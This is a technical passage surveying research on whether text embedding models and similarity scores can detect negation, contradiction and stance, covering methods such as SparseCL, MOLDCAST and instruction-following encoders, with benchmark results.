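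However, a score of 0.8 could also belong to a sentence that agrees with the anchor but is about a slightly different topic, or to a neutral sentence such as "The committee discussed the plan". Cosine similarity can rank the three committee sentences and the whale sentence sensibly, but a program can't determine from a score of 0.8 alone whether two sentences conflict.

Jørgensen and Breitung (2025), in *Margins in Contrastive Learning*, measured what an encoder loses when it learns to separate opposing classes. They fine-tuned encoders on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and separately on sarcastic and serious headlines. For each test sentence, they retrieved the 16 nearest training sentences and calculated two scores. The polarity score is the share of the 16 that have the same label as the test sentence. The similarity score is the average cosine similarity between the test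 sentence and those 16, computed with the encoder before fine-tuning. Both scores give the highest-ranked sentences more weight.

The table shows the results on film reviews for an encoder called e5-small.

| Training | Polarity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| In-batch negatives only | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| Triplet loss, margin 0.1 | 91.9 | 83.7 |
| Triplet loss, margin 5 | 89.3 | 81.8 |

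The small margin was better on both scores, probably because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. If the encoder scales its vectors to that length, it can never reach a margin of 5, so training never stops pushing the classes apart. With a margin of 0.1, training stops once an opposing sentence is slightly further away than an agreeing one. The trade-off was much worse for the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, where the same margin raised the polarity score from 63.0 to 80.6 but lowered the similarity score from 46.6 to 35.2.

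Some of the lost similarity may be an improvement. The score comes from the original encoder, so if that encoder places "a wonderful film" close to "a terrible film", correcting the mistake lowers the score. The task is also easier than finding contradictions, because every review is either positive or negative and one direction in the space can represent that label. With two classes, the lowest possible cosine is −1. Population figures don't divide into two such classes.

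### Giving more weight to some dimensions

If an encoder already represents negation but gives it too little weight in the cosine similarity, increasing that weight should help. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tried this on eight general-purpose encoders, including models from the BGE, GTE and E5 families.

Cao first measured how similar these encoders rate a sentence and its negation. A program negated the first sentence of each pair in STS-B, and Cao compared the original sentence's cosine with the negated copy to its cosine with the pair's second sentence. When people had rated the original pair below 1 out of 5, the negated copy scored higher 99 per cent of the time. For pairs rated between 3 and 4, it scored higher 52 per cent of the time. For near-paraphrases, rated above 4, the second sentence scored higher 77 per cent of the time. The encoders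 therefore rate a sentence and its negation roughly as similar as a pair that people rate 3 to 4. The overlap confound makes this look worse than it is, because the negated copy keeps nearly all of the original's words.

The re-weighting method uses the fact that a cosine is a sum with one term per dimension. For a sentence T, its paraphrase P and its negation N, let v_k be dimension k's term in cos(T, P) minus its term in cos(T, N). A dimension with a large v_k helps to place the paraphrase above the negation. Cao averages v_k over the training examples, divides by the largest average, and gives each dimension the weight

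w_k = exp(a·v̄_k) / Σᵢ exp(a·v̄ᵢ)

where v̄_k is the rescaled average and a controls how strongly the weights differ. With a = 2, the most useful dimension gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a dimension that makes no difference. Because the method multiplies both embeddings by the weights, that dimension's term in the dot product counts about 55 times as much. The encoder itself doesn't change.

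With weights learned from STS-B, the near-paraphrase scored higher than the negated copy in 81.9 per cent of cases on average, up from 77.3. The correlation with human ratings fell from 86.6 to 85.7. On SemAntoNeg, where guessing gives 33 per cent, the same weights raised accuracy only from 58.6 to 61.0 per cent. Weights learned from 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples raised accuracy on the rest from 59.2 to 73.7 per cent. Using 1,000 examples added only another 1.4 points.

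These gains are large for a method that needs so little data, but the weights seem to fit particular kinds of edit. For instance, 200 examples may be enough to find dimensions that respond to SemAntoNeg's combination of an antonym and a changed "not". The weighted score is also still a cosine, so it has the same limits on closeness and distance. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters and the ordinary cosine for everything else, which in practice gives a program two scores.

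### Information that the score doesn't use

Encoders for images and text show most clearly how a score can miss information that the embeddings contain. *Similarity Is Not Logic* used CLIP, one such encoder, to rank photos for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog". CLIP detected objects well. For queries without "no", a photo that contained the object scored above one that didn't in 88 per cent of comparisons. But adding "no" barely changed the rankings, and the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 across objects. For "no" queries, a photo without the object scored higher in only 11 per cent of comparisons.

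To find the cause, the researchers split the embedding t of a query into two parts. One part is a combination of the embeddings of the objects it mentions, and the remainder is at right angles to those. The score is then a sum:

v · t = v · t_objects + v · t_remainder

where v is the photo's embedding. For a negated query, the object part favours photos that contain the object, and it outweighs the remainder. Ranking photos by the remainder alone put the right photo first in 68 per cent of comparisons, so the negation was there but had too little influence. Multiplying the remainder by a large number raised the score for negated queries from 12 to about 66 per cent.

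This didn't work for "neither A nor B". The remainder pointed the wrong way and ranked the right photos first in only 17 per cent of comparisons. Five versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned, most of them for negation, scored between 9 and 19 per cent on the "no" queries. Calculating the probability that a photo contains the object and subtracting it from 1 gave 88.7 per cent. This subtraction happens outside the encoder, so it only works if a program has already identified what the query negates. That is harder to identify with sentences, because a document can contain many claims and the conflict may involve any of them.

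### SparseCL measures how concentrated a difference is

Xu and colleagues propose SparseCL, which adds a second score to the cosine. The score is based on the idea that a paraphrase changes many aspects of a sentence slightly, while a contradiction changes one aspect a lot. If an encoder learned to represent each aspect of meaning in its own dimension, the difference between two contradictory sentences would lie mostly in a few dimensions.

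The Hoyer measure expresses this as a number from 0 to 1. For a difference vector x with D dimensions,

H(x) = (√D − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length. In four dimensions, the differences (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. Two pairs of unit vectors with these differences would have the same cosine, but the Hoyer measure is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

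This measure isn't transitive, so A and B can both contradict C without contradicting each other. For example, in 768 dimensions, let A = (1, 0, 0, …, 0) and C = (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and let B be A with a tiny amount, less than 1/768, added to every dimension from the third on. A and C have a Hoyer score of 0.98, and B and C score above 0.95. A and B score almost 0 because their small difference is spread evenly across almost every dimension.

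SparseCL trains a second encoder with a loss like InfoNCE, but with the Hoyer measure in place of the cosine, contradictions as positives and paraphrases as hard negatives. The final score is

F = cos + α·H

where the cosine comes from an ordinary encoder and α is a weight chosen on separate data. The cosine finds passages on the right topic, and the Hoyer score moves contradictions up the list. Before this training, the median Hoyer score was 0.21 for paraphrases, contradictions and random pairs alike. Afterwards, on passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, it was 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and 0.21 for random pairs. With the encoder bge-base, NDCG@10 rose from 60.0 to 90.9 on the MS MARCO passages, from 59.5 to 96.7 on HotpotQA, and from 65.8 to 70.4 on ArguAna.

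Xu and colleagues also used SparseCL to clean a corpus. Adding contradictory passages to HotpotQA lowered the NDCG@10 of ordinary question answering from 67.6 to 56.7. They had a version of each passage known to be correct, and for each one they deleted the three passages that SparseCL ranked as most likely to contradict it. This raised the score to 65.2. Without a trusted version, the method can detect a conflict but can't identify which passage is wrong.

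### MOLDCAST adds a clash term

A vector index can't compute the Hoyer measure, so SparseCL has to take the 1,000 passages with the highest cosines and re-rank them. MOLDCAST, a method from late 2026, replaces the Hoyer score with one that an index can compute directly. A second encoder describes each passage by n slots. Every slot has a commitment a between 0 and 1, which is meant to show whether the passage says anything about some aspect, and a value v, a short list of numbers for what it says. The clash between a query q and a passage d is

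K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖²

where the sum runs over the slots. The clash is large if both texts commit to the same slot with different values. As in SparseCL, the final score is the cosine plus a weighted second term, cos + αK.

Expanding the squared distance turns each slot's part of the sum into three products:

a_q a_d ‖v_q − v_d‖² = a_q · (a_d‖v_d‖²) + (a_q‖v_q‖²) · a_d − 2(a_q v_q) · (a_d v_d)

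In each product, the first factor depends only on the query and the second only on the stored passage. A program can therefore put the query's factors in one vector and the passage's factors in another, and the clash is the dot product of the two vectors. For example, in a single slot with full commitment, suppose the query has the value 2, its paraphrase 2 and a contradiction 4. The query's vector is (1, 4, −4). The contradiction is stored as (16, 1, 4), so its clash with the query is 16 + 4 − 16 = 4. The paraphrase is stored as (4, 1, 2), so its clash is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

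This avoids both geometric problems. A text has one vector as a query and a different one as a stored passage, so the transitivity argument doesn't apply. The values also don't need to have length 1, and any number of population figures can have values far apart. With 16 slots of eight numbers each, a passage takes up 928 numbers, compared with 1,536 for SparseCL.

However, the clash is a distance, so it can't separate contradictions from unrelated text by itself. When the researchers ranked whole collections by the clash alone, unrelated passages came first and NDCG@10 was 0. The commitments should have prevented this by staying low for aspects that a passage doesn't mention, but in the trained models every slot has a high commitment on every passage. Only the cosine is left to find the right topic. The combined score is convenient for ranking, but a program that detects whether two texts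 conflict would have to check the cosine and the clash separately.

### Finding contradictions without reading the query

The two methods performed about equally well on SparseCL's three benchmarks. The MOLDCAST researchers then noticed that one of their slots separated GPT-4's contradictions from genuine descriptions by their style. The contradictions tended to contain placeholder names such as "John Doe", implausible facts, and claims that someone had remained obscure. A method that detects this style can find the contradictions without comparing them with any other text.

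To test this, the researchers replaced every query's learned representation with the average over all test queries. The cosine still compared the real query with each passage, but the second term now depended only on the passage. MOLDCAST kept 79 to 95 per cent of its gain over the cosine. SparseCL kept 79 per cent on ArguAna, 63 per cent on HotpotQA and 28 per cent on MS MARCO. The same weakness probably helped the encoders with the "Not true:" prompt, since the embedding of a query with that prefix only has to be close to those of texts that look like GPT-4 contradictions.

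This is the search equivalent of labelling an NLI hypothesis without seeing its premise. Xu and colleagues removed all human-written passages so that being machine-written wouldn't be a cue. But GPT-4 writes differently when asked to contradict something than when asked to paraphrase it.

### A benchmark from Wikipedia revisions

The researchers built a new benchmark from VitaminC, the fact-checking dataset of *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). The dataset contains Wikipedia sentences before and after an edit that reverses the verdict on some claim. The researchers back-translated the two versions, a and b, through German to get paraphrases a′ and b′, which they used as queries. For a′, the correct result is b and the distractor is a, and for b′ these roles are swapped. A method that ignores the query ranks the same version higher for both queries,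 so it can be right for at most half of them.

The table shows how often each method ranked the contradiction above the sentence that the query paraphrases. The middle column shows the results of the same test with averaged query representations.

| Score | Contradiction ranked above source | With averaged queries | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.2% | – | 53.5 |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% | 56.9 |
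| MOLDCAST | 39.9% | 12.5% | 62.1 |

Style no longer explains SparseCL's gain, and it explains less than a third of MOLDCAST's. The cosine's 1.2 per cent in the first column means that it ranked the sentence with the same meaning above the contradiction for 98.8 per cent of queries, as a similarity score should. Ranking by the lowest cosine would therefore score 98.8 per cent here, but it would also put unrelated sentences at the top of the list. It is harder to favour the contradiction while keeping unrelated text out.

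NDCG@10 measures both. Each query has only one correct result, the contradiction, so a method that always ranked the source first and the contradiction second would score 1/log₂3, or 63.1 out of 100. MOLDCAST scores slightly lower, at 62.1, and is a modest improvement on cosine similarity for someone who reads the first few results.

SparseCL's weak result doesn't seem to be due to bad training, since the same procedure reproduced its published score on HotpotQA. The median Hoyer score on the new benchmark was 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for sources. Every query is a rewording, so it differs from both the source and the contradiction in many small ways, which hide the one fact that changed. SparseCL assumes that a contradiction differs in only a few respects, and this assumption fails when the wording differs too.

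The benchmark provides little evidence about opposites such as approval and rejection. Of the test queries, 61 per cent involve a changed number, 21 per cent a changed name and 17 per cent other wording, such as "positive" reviews becoming "negative". Only 1 per cent, or about 40 queries, involve a negation. Some pairs may also be updates rather than contradictions.

MOLDCAST seems to do well mainly because it learned to recognize numbers. The researchers put the numbers 1 to 100 into five sentence templates and compared how strongly they clashed. The same number in two different sentences clashed about 5 per cent as much as two different numbers did. The size of the difference had no effect, so 6 clashed with 7 as much as with 90. MOLDCAST would therefore treat "about 1,200 residents" and "1,250 residents" as a serious conflict. Detecting different numbers is useful for checking facts, but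 there is no evidence yet that the clash term can detect a reversed verdict.

### Do instructions change what counts as similar?

Many current encoders accept an instruction, such as "Retrieve the answer to this question", along with the text. If the encoder follows the instruction, it can give the same sentence a different vector for each purpose, so a user could search for sentences that agree with a query and then separately for sentences that contradict it.

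Instructions can work well when they select one aspect of a text. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested encoders on customer messages that can be grouped by how the customer feels or by what the customer needs. A score of 100 means that an encoder ignores the instruction, and 200 means that it always follows it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which was trained with instructions, scored 190, while encoders trained without them scored 100. Luo and Chatziafratis raised the lower scores to between 125 and 158 without further training. They had a language model read each message with the question, then used its attention to weight each word. Asking what the committee decided would presumably give "approved" and "rejected" more weight, though the tests didn't include contradictions.

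Instructions are much less effective when they require an encoder to prefer something other than the most similar text. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) gave eight current encoders instructions to find the answer to a question, then added a paraphrase of each question to the collection being searched. The paraphrase is very similar to the query, but the instruction makes it a wrong result. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right passage first for 72.4 per cent of questions without the paraphrases and 1.4 per cent with them. Adding unrelated questions instead lowered this only to 68.5 per cent. On a set of science questions, random typing was among the best instructions for one encoder.

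Myntti and colleagues blame the choice of negatives. In ordinary training, the negatives are other passages, so an encoder never has to push a query away from its own paraphrase. When they included paraphrases of the query as negatives, the score on the difficult test rose from 1.4 to 47.0 per cent, while the ordinary score fell only from 72.4 to 70.6. Fine-tuning on the same data without these negatives didn't help.

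Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested queries that combine a claim with an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. Before fine-tuning, 39.7 per cent of the results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Removing the word "supporting" or "attacking" from the query changed its similarity to these wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. After fine-tuning with wrong-side arguments as hard negatives, the average change was 0.238, and the share of wrong-side results fell to 2 per cent.

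The encoder had then become worse at matching the topic. On a second set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent, a problem that Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. All the negatives in training had been on the right topic, so training did little to keep the encoder sensitive to topic. Using equal numbers of wrong-side negatives, wrong-topic negatives and negatives with both faults reduced the problem. They also replaced half of the wrong-side arguments with versions by Gemini 3.5 Flash that kept most of the original wording but reversed the conclusion. With both changes, the share of wrong-topic results on a third set fell from 11.7 to 7.8 per cent, and the encoder had its highest overall score.

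Two smaller encoders couldn't keep both distinctions. With the mixed negatives, Instructor-XL returned fewer arguments on the wrong topic, but its share of wrong-side results rose from 17.5 to 31.4 per cent. Sparacino and colleagues also re-ranked the fine-tuned Qwen encoder's results with an ordinary cross-encoder, which reads the query and the argument together. The share of wrong-side arguments went from 2 per cent back up to 35.3 per cent, because the cross-encoder had learned to judge relevance, not stance.
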